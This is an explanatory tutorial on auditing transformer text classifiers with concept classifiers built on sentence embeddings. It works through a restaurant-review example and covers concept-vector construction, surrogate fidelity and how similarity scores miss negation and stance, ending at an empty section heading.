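# Concept classifiers on sentence embeddings for auditing transformer decisions

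## What a concept classifier is and what an audit asks of it

A concept classifier is a program that checks a text for each named property on a list, such as "overpriced" or "slow service", and uses only the results to assign the text to a class. Auditors of machine-learning systems use these classifiers because the systems they examine have no such list. Most of those systems are transformers, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models. An auditor who inspects a transformer to see why it rejected a text finds hundreds or thousands of unnamed numbers.

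The running example is a transformer that labels restaurant reviews positive or negative. It is the audited model, the classifier whose decisions somebody wants explained. Suppose a booking site ranks restaurants by their share of positive labels, so owners have a reason to ask about those decisions. A concept is a text property with a human-readable name, and the auditor works with three: "overpriced", "good food" and "slow service".

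### How the transformer reaches a label

The transformer splits the review into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. In every layer, a step called attention adds information from the other tokens to each token's vector, so "cold" in "cold soup" can end up with a different vector from "cold" in "cold beer". BERT, the 2018 transformer on which many text classifiers are based, has 12 or 24 layers depending on its size. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) describes the step after these layers as a simple function that turns their output into a label.

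That last step really is simple. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, write it out for a language model that answers with one of two class words. After the final layer the model holds a vector z for the input. Each class has a vector of its own, u₊ and u₋, and the score of a class is the dot product of z with that vector: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. The difference between the two scores is

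ℓ(x) = z · (u₊ − u₋)

and it equals the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two class probabilities. If ℓ is above zero, the label is positive.

The decision therefore comes down to one dot product, which is hard to audit because z is hard to interpret. *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) attributes this to the individual coordinates of a transformer's internal vectors not corresponding to stable evidence that a person could recognise. For example, nobody can identify a coordinate of z that stands for price, and there may not be one.

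### Sentence embeddings and cosine similarity

A concept classifier also works on vectors, but on vectors built for comparison. A sentence embedding is a fixed-length vector that a trained encoder assigns to a text, so that texts of similar meaning get similar vectors. The encoder is usually a transformer too, though it need not be the audited one. The usual measure of "similar" is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

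cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Suppose an encoder produces only two numbers per text, and the vector (4, 3) stands for "overpriced". The review "Thirty dollars for a bowl of plain pasta" has the embedding (3, 4). The dot product of the two vectors is 4×3 + 3×4 = 24. Both have length 5 (√(16 + 9) = 5), so their cosine similarity is 24/(5×5) = 0.96. A second review, "Our waiter vanished for an hour", has the embedding (−3, 4). Its dot product with (4, 3) is −12 + 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0 and the two vectors are at a right angle. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so stretching (3, 4) to (6, 8) leaves the similarity at 0.96. Real encoders produce hundreds of numbers per text, but the formula is the same and the result always lies between −1 and 1.

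In real embeddings, a review that praises the low prices does not necessarily land at −1, directly opposite "overpriced". One encoder in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) places the negation of a sentence closer to the original than it places a lightly corrupted copy.

### The concept test and the chain to a label

The vector that stands for a concept in the embedding space is its concept vector. The simplest way to get one is to run the concept's name through the encoder, and there are better ways. The similarity between a text's embedding E(x) and the concept vector v_c is the concept score. A concept test turns the score into a yes or a no:

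concept c is present in text x when cos(E(x), v_c) ≥ t_c

Here t_c is a threshold that the builder of the classifier picks or fits separately for each concept. Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, state nearly the same test for image networks. They leave the similarity measure open and use a strict ">", which changes the result only when a score equals the threshold.

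The whole chain runs from text to embedding, from embedding to scores, from scores to tests, and from tests to a label. Take the review "The lamb was superb, but it took fifty minutes to arrive and the bill made us wince." With made-up figures, the middle of the chain could look like this:

| Concept | Score | Threshold | Test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good food | 0.52 | 0.40 | yes | +2.0 |
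| overpriced | 0.41 | 0.35 | yes | −1.5 |
| slow service | 0.47 | 0.38 | yes | −1.0 |

The weights are part of the combining rule. A common choice is logistic regression, which *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (2024) also uses. It counts each yes as 1 and each no as 0, multiplies these values by their weights, adds the products and a constant, and converts the sum a into a probability with σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). With the constant at zero, the review's sum is 2.0 − 1.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, and σ(−0.5) is about 0.38. The probability of "positive" is below one half, so the label is negative.

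A yes-or-no label is attractive because anyone can check it by hand, but it can be ambiguous. A "no" for "good food" may mean that the food was bad or that the reviewer never mentioned it. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) avoids this problem by letting a concept such as "Food" be positive, negative or unknown.

### Origins

This chain draws on three lines of work, the first of which dealt with images. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested how sensitive a trained image classifier was to concepts it had never been trained on. They collected example images of a concept, such as stripes, along with random images, recorded the network's internal activations for both groups, and trained a linear classifier to tell the groups apart. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept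 activation vector. The change in the "zebra" score when an image's activations are moved slightly along that vector shows how sensitive the class is to stripes. They also sorted images by cosine similarity to a concept vector, which is effectively a concept score. When they sorted images of stripes by a "CEO" concept, the top three were pinstripes.

Text still lacked an embedding that was both fast to compute and usable. BERT compares two sentences by processing them together, so finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences takes about 50 million runs, which Reimers and Gurevych estimate at about 65 hours. Embedding each sentence once and comparing the vectors takes about five seconds. But averaging BERT's raw output vectors gave poor embeddings, whose similarities correlated less well with human judgements (0.55) than those from averages of much older word vectors (0.61). Reimers and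 Gurevych raised the correlation to 0.75 by fine-tuning the network on about a million sentence pairs labelled as contradiction, entailment or neutral. Later encoders were trained on far more pairs. *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (2024) uses one fine-tuned on a billion.

A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts first and computes its label from those predictions alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived this older idea for deep networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They write the model as f(g(x)), where g maps the input to concepts and f maps the concepts to the label. They tested it on knee x-rays, with concepts such as bone spurs, and on bird photographs, with concepts such as wing colour. On the x-rays, their best versions made slightly smaller errors than an ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441). On the birds, the best version misclassified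 19.9% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) combined sentence embeddings with a concept bottleneck for text. For Yelp reviews, they used ChatGPT to generate 248 concepts, scored every review against every concept by the dot product of their sentence embeddings, and trained a concept layer on top of a transformer to reproduce the scores. They kept the scores as numbers instead of setting a threshold for each concept. With 560,000 training reviews, the encoder runs about 560,000 times, once per review and once per concept, whereas a method that examines each review-concept pair separately would need almost 139 million runs. The classifier reached 93.1% accuracy, against 97.8% for an ordinary fine-tuned transformer. A correction step closed the gap, but it uses the true class of each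 training review, which should make an auditor suspicious.

### What an auditor wants to know

An owner who disputes a label will ask which properties drove the decision. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) poses questions of this kind: did this concept matter, and which concept mattered more? In the table above, "overpriced" pulled the review down the most, and "good food" was not enough to offset it and the slow service. Software can also answer such questions for whole classes. For the class "Sports" of a news classifier, the library *Interpreto* (2025) prints a list of machine-written concept descriptions with importance figures that start at 0.112.

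A regulator is more likely to ask whether the model relies on a forbidden property. Suppose the booking site has promised that a restaurant's national cuisine will not count against it. Ranjbar and colleagues raise a similar concern, noting that detectors of toxic language may rely on mentions of identity groups. Explaining one decision cannot settle such a question, because it concerns a pattern over many reviews. The auditor also has to include the property among the concepts tested. If a concept classifier tests only for price, food and service, its explanations will never include cuisine, even if the transformer relies on it, so the absence of cuisine is not evidence that the promise was kept.

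A counterfactual explanation, as *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) defines it, identifies the smallest change to the input that would move the prediction to a desired result. In the example, switching "slow service" from yes to no raises the sum from −0.5 to +0.5 and the probability to 0.62, so the label becomes positive. Deliberately changing a concept to see how the output responds is called an intervention, but this one changes only an entry in a table. Koh and colleagues likewise note that their interventions alter the model's predicted concept, not the concept in reality. If an owner speeds up the kitchen, the new reviews will differ in wording throughout, and the result from the table may not hold when the transformer classifies them.

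### Three things an explanation can describe

The sentence "This review is negative because it complains about the price" can be a claim about the text, the concept classifier, or the audited model. Each claim needs its own evidence, and most of the confusion about concept explanations comes from using evidence for one claim to support another.

A claim about the text concerns what the reviewer wrote and how people read it. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) introduces a dataset that separates such claims from claims about a model. Crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 real restaurant reviews to change one aspect of the visit (food, service, ambiance or noise) while keeping the rest the same, which brought the total to 15,089 texts. In a toy example, human readers give four stars to a review with excellent lobster, excellent decor and a rude waiter, and two stars to the same review with terrible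 lobster. The two-star drop is the effect of food on human ratings. The effect of food on a classifier is the difference between its outputs for the two versions. The paper defines these effects separately, and they can differ.

As a claim about the concept classifier, the sentence is easy to check, because the arithmetic is all on the table.

The claim that matters to the owner and the regulator is the one about the audited model, and there are two ways to establish it. One is to build the concepts into the transformer so that its label has to pass through them, as in a concept bottleneck model. The final rule f is then part of the audited model, so whatever is true of f is true of the model. But the step g, which decides whether "overpriced" is present, is still an opaque network. A transformer with a bottleneck fitted today is also a new model, while the labels in dispute came from the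 old one. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn more generally that "inherently interpretable" is a claim somebody has to verify, and that such models deserve the same tests as any other.

The other way is to leave the transformer alone and imitate it. A surrogate is a simpler model trained to reproduce the audited model's outputs, and its fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two models' outputs match. Fidelity differs from faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation describes what determines the audited model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They say a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it.

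A concept surrogate can have high fidelity without being faithful. Suppose the transformer has learned to treat any dollar amount as a bad sign because reviewers in its training data mostly mentioned prices when complaining. A surrogate that tests for "overpriced" may agree with the transformer on 95 of 100 reviews, which is 95% fidelity, and still give the wrong reason nearly every time price comes up. A review that says "nine dollars for a plate this good is a steal" would expose the difference, if the auditor tested one like it.

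Chlenski and colleagues measured a gap of this sort among eleven language models answering yes-or-no questions. They compared the models' log-odds, then deleted sentences from the prompts one at a time and compared how the log-odds changed. Across pairs of models, the median squared correlation was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the responses to deletion. Their surrogates were other language models, not concept classifiers. The gap also narrowed or reversed on questions that both models got right, so some of the agreement on answers came from factual knowledge the models shared. That result offers little reassurance for an audit, because the disputed labels are often the ones the model got wrong, and a surrogate's fidelity can come mostly from easy reviews that nobody disputes.

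## How a named concept becomes a vector

Someone has to choose which concepts to test for before an auditor can compute their vectors, and a bad list will spoil the audit even if the vectors are good.

### Where the list comes from

Asking experts is the way to write a list of concepts that takes the most work. *AI-enabled Automation for Completeness Checking of Privacy Policies* (2021) describes a program that checks whether a company's privacy policy contains what the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires. The researchers read the relevant articles, drafted a list of concepts and discussed it with three legal experts in about 30 hours of meetings. After four rounds of roughly a month each, they had 56 concepts, such as the right to complain and the transfer of data outside Europe. The experts also suggested cookies, which privacy policies often mention. A list drawn from the law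 alone would have omitted them because, according to the paper, the GDPR does not regulate cookies.

But experts tend to list what ought to matter. If a transformer treats any dollar amount as a bad sign, as in the earlier example, it relies on something few restaurant critics would think to list.

Using an ontology, a ready-made catalogue of concepts and the relations between them, takes much less work. Simhi and Markovitch (2022), in *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization*, take theirs from Wikipedia's category graph, which has 37 categories at the top level of their version and 3,467 at the third. However, encyclopedias are organized by subject, so they mostly lack concepts for opinions, such as "overpriced", which someone auditing restaurant reviews might need. Simhi and Markovitch ran their classification tests only on topics because their categories lacked the concepts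 needed for sentiment.

An auditor can get a list in minutes by asking a language model what is typical of each class, as Sun and colleagues did for Yelp reviews. Such a list is likely to contain what people generally associate with the name of the class and to miss the quirks of a particular dataset. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that the "budget" category in that document collection includes check stubs and requests for campaign contributions, which a language model given only the word "budget" would be unlikely to suggest. Some methods have a language model answer a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about each text and use the answers as an embedding. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, report that these embeddings do not yet seem to match ordinary ones, probably because it is hard to find a set of questions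 that works across different texts.

Clustering starts from the data instead. Software groups similar texts or words, and each group becomes a concept. This can find the check stubs, but a rare property may never form a group, and complaints about price may be scattered across pizza, sushi and brunch groups.

A group also starts without a name. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), nine people named 100 machine-made concepts after seeing only each concept's typical words, which are the words that appear more often under the concept than overall. If the list were "bill, dollars, charged, tip", one person might write "overpriced" and another "mentions payment". The vector is the same under either name, but only "overpriced" implies a complaint.

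### Embedding the name

With a list in hand, the quickest construction is to run the name through the encoder E:

v_c = E(name of c)

Builders often put the concept's name into a sentence before embedding it. The benchmark *BTZSC* (2026) uses templates such as "The overall sentiment within the Amazon product review is positive", embeds them and compares them with the embedded text by cosine similarity. A full sentence resembles a sentence encoder's training data, but the template's own meaning also shifts every concept vector towards Amazon product reviews. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which describes a way to search for concepts inside neural networks, corrects for this kind of shift by also measuring the similarity to the empty template and subtracting it.

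*Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026) lists the mismatch between a one-word name and a long review among the weaknesses of this approach. A definition gives the encoder more text. *Automatic Labelling with Open-source LLMs using Dynamic Label Schema Integration* (2025) distinguishes names of about five words from descriptions of about fifty. Subject-matter experts wrote the descriptions for its in-house data, and a language model wrote them for public datasets after seeing a few training examples. *Description-Enhanced Label Embedding Contrastive Learning for Text Classification* (2023) takes up to three dictionary definitions per label, averages their BERT vectors and adds the result to the label's own vector.

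A definition can be correct in ordinary English and still describe the wrong concept. For example, no ordinary dictionary entry for "budget" mentions check stubs. For an audit, it is safer to write the definition after reading texts from the dataset.

### Conceptualizing Embedding Spaces

Simhi and Markovitch built their whole method, Conceptualizing Embedding Spaces (CES), on name vectors. It embeds the name of every concept once. For a new text x, it then lists the similarity to each of the n concepts:

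CES(x) = (cos(E(x), v₁), cos(E(x), v₂), …, cos(E(x), v_n))

The method replaces a vector of unnamed numbers with one in which each number corresponds to a named concept. It works with any encoder that turns text into a vector, and it needs no extra training. For the sentence "This is now a very contagious virus", the highest-scoring third-level Wikipedia categories are viruses, infectious diseases and disease outbreaks. Viral marketing ranks fifth, presumably because of the shared word.

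Thousands of categories are too many for most purposes and a few dozen are too vague, so CES can grow a list to suit the texts:

1. It starts with the 37 top-level categories, scores a sample of the texts against them and averages the scores.
2. It takes the category with the highest average and adds the best of its subcategories.
3. It scores the sample again with the longer list and repeats until the list has the desired size, which was 768 in the main experiments, to match the number of coordinates in the embedding.

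The "best" subcategories are those that share many parent categories with their siblings, a criterion that helps exclude stray links in Wikipedia's graph. If the texts have class labels, the algorithm also favours splitting a category that ranks highest for texts from several classes, since that category does little to separate the classes.

To test how much of the embeddings' information the concept scores preserve, Simhi and Markovitch trained one classifier on the original embeddings and another on the concept scores, on each of seven topic datasets. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, the two classifiers gave the same answer on 61% to 96% of texts, depending on the dataset. With a nearest-neighbour method, they agreed on 75% to 98%.

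They also explain why these figures are not enough. Attaching a random English word to each coordinate of the embedding would give 100% agreement, because the numbers would not change. The words would be readable, but readers would learn nothing about the embedding from them.

The researchers picked two classes from each of four datasets and trained a classifier on the embeddings. For each dataset, they then drew ten texts that it had classified correctly and ten that it had misclassified (seven in one dataset). Three graduate students saw only the top three concepts for each text and chose a class by majority vote. Their vote matched the random forest on 65% to 85% of texts, and a simpler classifier, which picks the class with the nearest average embedding, on 75% to 82%.

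Including the random forest's errors was a good idea, because a student who guessed the true class every time would match the forest on only about half of the texts. Higher agreement therefore suggests that the concepts reflect the embedding and not merely the topic of the text. But the samples are tiny. On the Yahoo dataset, 65% is 13 texts out of 20, and coin flips would do at least that well about one time in eight.

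Three language models, all sentence encoders, then took the students' place. Each compared the top three concepts with the class names and chose the closer class. Their choices matched the classifiers' on 53% to 90% of texts. In 22 of 24 comparisons, CES beat methods that assign one word or concept to each coordinate. One of the three was the encoder that CES was explaining, so the results from the other two deserve more weight.

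Encoders can also disagree about the same text. For "FC Barcelona", one ranks the government of Spain, Spanish people and Catalan culture highest, while another ranks team sports first. Concept scores therefore describe how one encoder represents a text, and an auditor who uses a different encoder from the audited model's may be measuring the wrong representation.

### What a change of wording does

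Simhi and Markovitch tested whether the wording of a concept matters by adding two subcategories to each name, in the form "X such as Y and Z". Agreement between the two classifiers changed by at most about one percentage point. This is only limited reassurance, because both versions contain the original name and they trained a new random forest for each version, which could compensate for any shift in the scores. A concept test with a fixed threshold would not compensate for such a shift.

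Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder*, tried much harsher changes. The model in question picks a label for a question from options that the user words freely. Beskorovainyi kept the same 1,000 questions, with five options each, and changed only how the labels were worded:

| Wording of the labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| English key | 95.7% |
| English-derived jargon | 63.3% |
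| Abbreviations | 40.3% |
| Opaque codes | 26.5% |
| (guessing) | 20% |

The model's training data included the English keys, so part of the drop comes from unfamiliarity. A later release, trained on labels in more wordings, reached 85.5% on jargon but did no better on abbreviations. The model also processes the question and the label together instead of comparing two embeddings, so the percentages do not carry over to cosine scores. The cause of the drop probably still applies, because the encoder has only the words of the name to work from.

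Synonyms are a subtler problem than codes. "Overpriced", "expensive" and "poor value" produce different vectors, and "expensive" also fits a review that says a costly dinner was worth the price. An auditor who relies on name vectors should try several wordings and check whether the explanations change.

### Averaging example texts

Example texts make the auditor less dependent on any single phrase. The average vector is the mean of the embeddings of n texts that have the concept:

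v_c = (E(x₁) + … + E(x_n)) / n

The privacy-policy program is about the simplest working case. Abualhaija, Ceci and Briand (2023), in *Legal Requirements Analysis*, present its method as a general recipe: collect the sentences that people have marked with a concept, average their vectors, and accept a new sentence if its similarity to the average exceeds a cut-off. The program computes each sentence's vector by averaging older word vectors with 100 numbers each. Its cut-off is 0.9, the highest value its builders tried.

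One of its concepts is that a company obtained personal data indirectly. A sentence about information obtained from third parties scores 0.91 and passes. A sentence about disclosing data to tax authorities "or other third parties" scores 0.43 and fails, although a search for "third parties" would have matched both.

The most specific of the 56 concepts had too few marked sentences for this method, so the program uses keywords for them instead. For the broader concepts, it combines the similarity test with trained classifiers and, in some cases, keywords. On 48 new policies, 92.1% of the concepts it reported were present, and it found 95.3% of those present. These figures are for the combined methods and do not show how well the averaged vectors would do alone.

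An average also represents some concepts better than others. "Slow service" might cover late food, a waiter who never comes and a queue at the till, and the mean of such examples may not be close to any of them. *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not* (2018) measures this variety for single words by averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs of examples. An auditor can do the same with reviews and split a concept whose examples are too far apart.

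### Subtracting texts without the concept

Averages have another weakness: they keep everything the examples share, including the fact that they are all restaurant reviews. The difference vector removes much of this by subtracting the mean of texts without the concept:

v_c = mean of E(x) with the concept − mean of E(x) without it

In a made-up space for four short reviews, the first number rises with talk about the meal and the second with complaints about price. The two reviews that describe something as overpriced have the vectors (5, 2) and (3, 4), which average to (4, 3). The other two have (5, −1) and (3, 1), which average to (4, 0). The difference vector is (4, 3) − (4, 0) = (0, 3). A fifth review, "Daylight robbery", was not used in either average.

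| Review | Overpriced? | Vector | Similarity to average vector | Similarity to difference vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lovely meal, absurd bill" | yes | (5, 2) | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| "Thirty dollars for a salad is a rip-off" | yes | (3, 4) | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| "Great food at friendly prices" | no | (5, −1) | 0.67 | −0.20 |
| "We had the fish and shared a dessert" | no | (3, 1) | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| "Daylight robbery" | new | (1, 4) | 0.78 | 0.97 |

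The average vector ranks the new review fourth, behind a harmless remark about fish, because the new review hardly mentions a meal. The difference vector ranks it first, but gives "Lovely meal, absurd bill" a score of only 0.37, barely above the remark about fish, because most of that review is about the food.

The concept vector depends on which examples the auditor subtracts. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) distinguishes contrasting a concept with its opposite from contrasting it with its absence. In the table, "friendly prices" is the opposite of overpriced, while the fish review does not mention price. Subtracting only "friendly prices" gives the difference vector (−1, 4) and a score of 0.14 for "Lovely meal, absurd bill". Subtracting only the fish review gives (1, 2) and raises that score to 0.75. *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual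 contexts* (2025) uses the opposite, subtracting the mean of negative sentences from the mean of positive ones. That makes sense for sentiment, which runs between two poles. But most reviews that lack the concept "overpriced" never mention price, so the contrast set should include many of them.

The difference vector can also encode a topic. If most of the overpriced examples come from steakhouses and most of the others from cafés, the vector will partly represent steak. *CG-Probes* (2026) guards against this by pairing texts on the same topic and averaging the differences within pairs. This gives the same vector as subtracting one group's average from the other's, so the benefit comes entirely from the choice of texts. The rewritten restaurant reviews in CEBaB could supply such pairs for food and service.

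The same subtraction works on activations inside the audited model, but the resulting vector lies in that model's activation space rather than in a separate encoder's embedding space.

### Near-duplicate concepts

Concept lists from any source tend to contain near-synonyms, which can crowd out other concepts. When Simhi and Markovitch gave one encoder the text "Manhattan Project", its top three concepts were nuclear technology, nuclear power and nuclear energy, so a reader shown only those three would in effect get one reason.

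Duplicate concepts do more damage in a weighted sum. The restaurant classifier gave "overpriced" a weight of −1.5 and "slow service" −1.0. Suppose the auditor adds "too expensive", and its test always gives the same answer as "overpriced". Any two weights that add up to −1.5 then produce the same labels. With −0.75 each, slow service looks like the most serious complaint. With −3.0 and +1.5, being too expensive seems to count in the restaurant's favour. No split fits the data better than another, so the ranking of reasons depends on how the software fits the weights.

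Auditors can look for duplicate concepts by computing the cosine similarity between concept vectors. *ESNERA* (2025) does this with averaged vectors to find labels, such as "address" and "location", that may be worth merging across datasets. A person should still read each pair before merging it, because opposites such as "overpriced" and "good value" are both about price and may also have similar vectors.

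## What a similarity score detects and what it misses

The sentence "The set menu is not overpriced at all" plainly denies the concept "overpriced", but its concept score will probably still be high because both are about paying too much. A high score is good evidence that a text deals with a concept's topic, but much weaker evidence that the text asserts the concept. The concept test counts a high score as a "yes" whether the text asserts the concept or denies it.

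### What training rewards

Most current sentence encoders learn by contrastive training. The developers collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as two paraphrases or a question and its answer, and mix in other texts from the same collection. For a text a with partner p and other texts n₁, n₂ and so on, a common loss is

loss = −log [ exp(s(a, p)/τ) / (exp(s(a, p)/τ) + Σ exp(s(a, nᵢ)/τ)) ]

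Here s is cosine similarity and τ is a small constant, say 0.05. Training adjusts the encoder to reduce the loss, which is small when the partner scores well above the other texts.

Suppose a is "The pasta was overpriced", its partner "They charge far too much for pasta" scores 0.80, and the only other text, "The car park closes at ten", scores 0.30. The loss is about 0.00005, so the encoder can learn almost nothing more from this example, even though it only had to distinguish pasta prices from car parks. If the other text is instead "The pasta was not overpriced at all", which scores 0.85, the loss rises to 1.31 and training pushes the denial away from a. But a random selection of other texts will rarely include a denial of a, so the encoder gets little training on "not". Developers can add denials deliberately, and Sentence-BERT's training pairs did include contradictions.

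*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) traces the problem further back, to how language models learn words from the surrounding text. Opposites such as "cheap" and "overpriced" can have similar vectors because they appear in similar contexts. Its remedy is to fine-tune the encoder on contrasting examples written by a large language model.

The human ratings used to evaluate encoders don't help much either, because the usual scale has no rule for scoring a text against its denial. As Cao (2025) describes it in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, 0 means that two texts are on different topics, 0.2 that they share only a topic, and 1 that they are equivalent. Opitz and colleagues add that a similarity score can mix several things, including relatedness, relevance and word overlap, and you can't tell from the number alone which of them raised it.

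### Negation in current encoders

Cao's first example is the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Human raters gave a paraphrase of it a similarity of 0.96, but eight of nine encoders placed a negated version closer to the original than the paraphrase was. The ninth scored the two equally.

The results on the full benchmark are more moderate. For sentence pairs that people rated as nearly equivalent (0.8 to 1), the encoders scored the paraphrase as more similar to the original than the negation was in 77% of cases on average. For pairs rated as roughly equivalent (0.6 to 0.8), the negation scored higher in 52% of cases. A sentence's negation is therefore about as close to it as a loose paraphrase is. If a concept test's threshold is low enough to catch loosely worded complaints about price, it will also let in many denials.

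Cao also used a harder test in which the encoder has to pick the correct paraphrase from three candidates that combine negations with opposites, as when "not cheap" restates "expensive". Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

| Encoder | Correct | Correct after re-weighting |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 32% | 45% |
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 48% | 66% |
| SFR-Embedding-2_R | 59% | 72% |
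| multilingual-e5 | 70% | 80% |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 82% | 87% |

SFR-Embedding-2_R and gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct are both built on language models with about seven billion parameters, yet they are 23 points apart, so size alone does not determine the score. All of these encoders predate mid-2025, and newer ones may do better.

The last column comes from a correction to cosine similarity, which is a sum with one term per coordinate. For each of 200 training examples, Cao computed how strongly each coordinate's term favoured the paraphrase over the negation, and then gave the most helpful coordinates more weight. Cao did not change the encoder, so the embeddings must already have contained information about negation for the correction to work.

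*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for models that embed both images and text. It finds that the shift from the vector for "X" to the vector for "not X" is about 31% of the embedding's length and has a fairly similar direction for different concepts (the average cosine between shifts is 0.62). A shift of that size hardly affects cosine similarity. Two vectors of length 1 that differ by 0.31 have a cosine of 1 − 0.31²/2, or about 0.95.

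An auditor might recover part of the loss with a better concept vector. When building a difference vector for "overpriced", it makes sense to include sentences such as "not overpriced at all" among the texts without the concept. The subtraction may then capture the difference between asserting and denying the concept, which the concept's name alone cannot provide.

### Concept Separation Curves

*Finding Meaning in Embeddings* describes a method, Concept Separation Curves, that lets an auditor check how an encoder handles "not" without labelled data. For each sentence, a program creates up to three copies with an article ("a" or "the") inserted at a random place, and up to three with "not" inserted instead. It measures each copy's cosine similarity to the original and plots one curve for each kind of copy. Inserting an article barely changes the meaning, so the article curve should sit near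 1, with the "not" curve clearly below it. The overlap between the curves ranges from 0 (completely separate) to 1 (coinciding).

The tests covered 4,738 short Dutch descriptions of job skills, 94 English survey questions, and about 2.6 million web sentences in each language. The "short" columns contain only web sentences about as long as the skill descriptions.

| Encoder | Dutch skills | Dutch web, short | Dutch web, all | English web, short | English web, all | English survey |
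|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroNLP (Dutch) | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| LaBSE (multilingual) | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| TF-IDF (weighted word counts) | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| FastText (Dutch version) | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| RobBERTa | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| MPNet | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

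GroNLP passes on short Dutch sentences but fails in English, which it was not trained for. LaBSE does best on the English texts, though its curves overlap by more than a third. RobBERTa and MPNet fail everywhere. The encoders that can separate the curves do worse on longer sentences. GroNLP's overlap on Dutch web text rises from 0.09 to 0.29 when longer sentences are included. One added word is a smaller part of a longer sentence, so it moves the vector less.

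I would not read too much into the ranking, though.

TF-IDF only counts words and gives rare ones more weight, yet it beats RoBERTa and MPNet on every dataset. Because it doesn't represent meaning, a low overlap may only reflect that "not" is rarer than "the". The MPNet result is also strange, because inserting a single word sometimes sent the similarity close to −1. That is hard to reconcile with Cao's tests, where the similarities of an MPNet sentence encoder correlated at 0.86 with human ratings. The two papers may have used different versions, or one of the runs may have gone wrong. Inserting "not" in a random place also often breaks the sentence instead of negating it, so an auditor would learn more from fifty real denials written in the style of the reviews.

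### Stance and speaker

A reviewer who writes "People say this place is overpriced and slow. Ignore them" is defending the restaurant, but the text could pass the concept tests for high prices and slow service, which both count against the restaurant. A correction for negation may not help because the word "not" doesn't appear.

An embedding is one vector for the whole text, with no separate place for who holds an opinion or whether the writer shares it. A similarity score may therefore misjudge a review that reports someone else's opinion, such as "My brother-in-law called it overpriced, but he thinks that about everywhere", or a sarcastic one, such as "Forty dollars for toast, what a bargain". This is inferred from how the score works, not from measured errors. An auditor can test a particular classifier by collecting reviews that report other people's opinions and counting how many it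 wrongly accepts.

### One sentence in a long review

A review may spend nine sentences on the food and one on the price. Many encoders average their token vectors to get the embedding, which dilutes the price sentence. As a simplified case, suppose all the sentence vectors have the same length, the price sentence points exactly along the concept vector, and the k food sentences share one direction at a right angle to it. The cosine between their average and the concept vector is then 1/√(1 + k²), which is 0.71 with one food sentence, 0.32 with three and 0.11 with nine. In real encoders, the sentences influence one another before averaging, so the decline will not follow this formula exactly.

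A related problem is that a concept's name, such as "slow service", may be two words long while the review is two hundred. The auditor wants to know whether the review contains the concept, which is a one-way relation, but cosine similarity is symmetric and falls whenever the review also covers something else.

Box embeddings, which Opitz and colleagues describe, can represent the one-way relation by making each text a box instead of a point. Suppose the concept's box measures 4 by 3 and the review's box, which lies inside it, measures 2 by 3. The overlap has an area of 6, which is all of the review's box, so the review falls under the concept. The same overlap is only half of the concept's box, so the concept does not fall under the review. Sizes and overlaps are products of many numbers in high dimensions, so they shrink towards zero and make training difficult.

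Scoring by sentence is a much easier fix. The auditor splits the review, embeds each sentence and keeps the highest concept score. Opitz and colleagues describe similar methods that divide texts into smaller statements, which require one encoder run per statement. They don't report how much accuracy this adds, but the privacy-policy program from the previous section also works sentence by sentence. The Concept Separation Curves offer some indirect support too, since GroNLP and LaBSE detected "not" more reliably in short sentences.

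Splitting reviews into sentences also creates problems. A review with thirty sentences has thirty chances to pass a test by accident, so long reviews will produce more false positives at the same threshold. Splitting also separates "People say this place is overpriced and slow" from "Ignore them", which makes the speaker problem worse. Keeping each sentence with its neighbours may be a reasonable compromise.

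### Tracing a score to pairs of words

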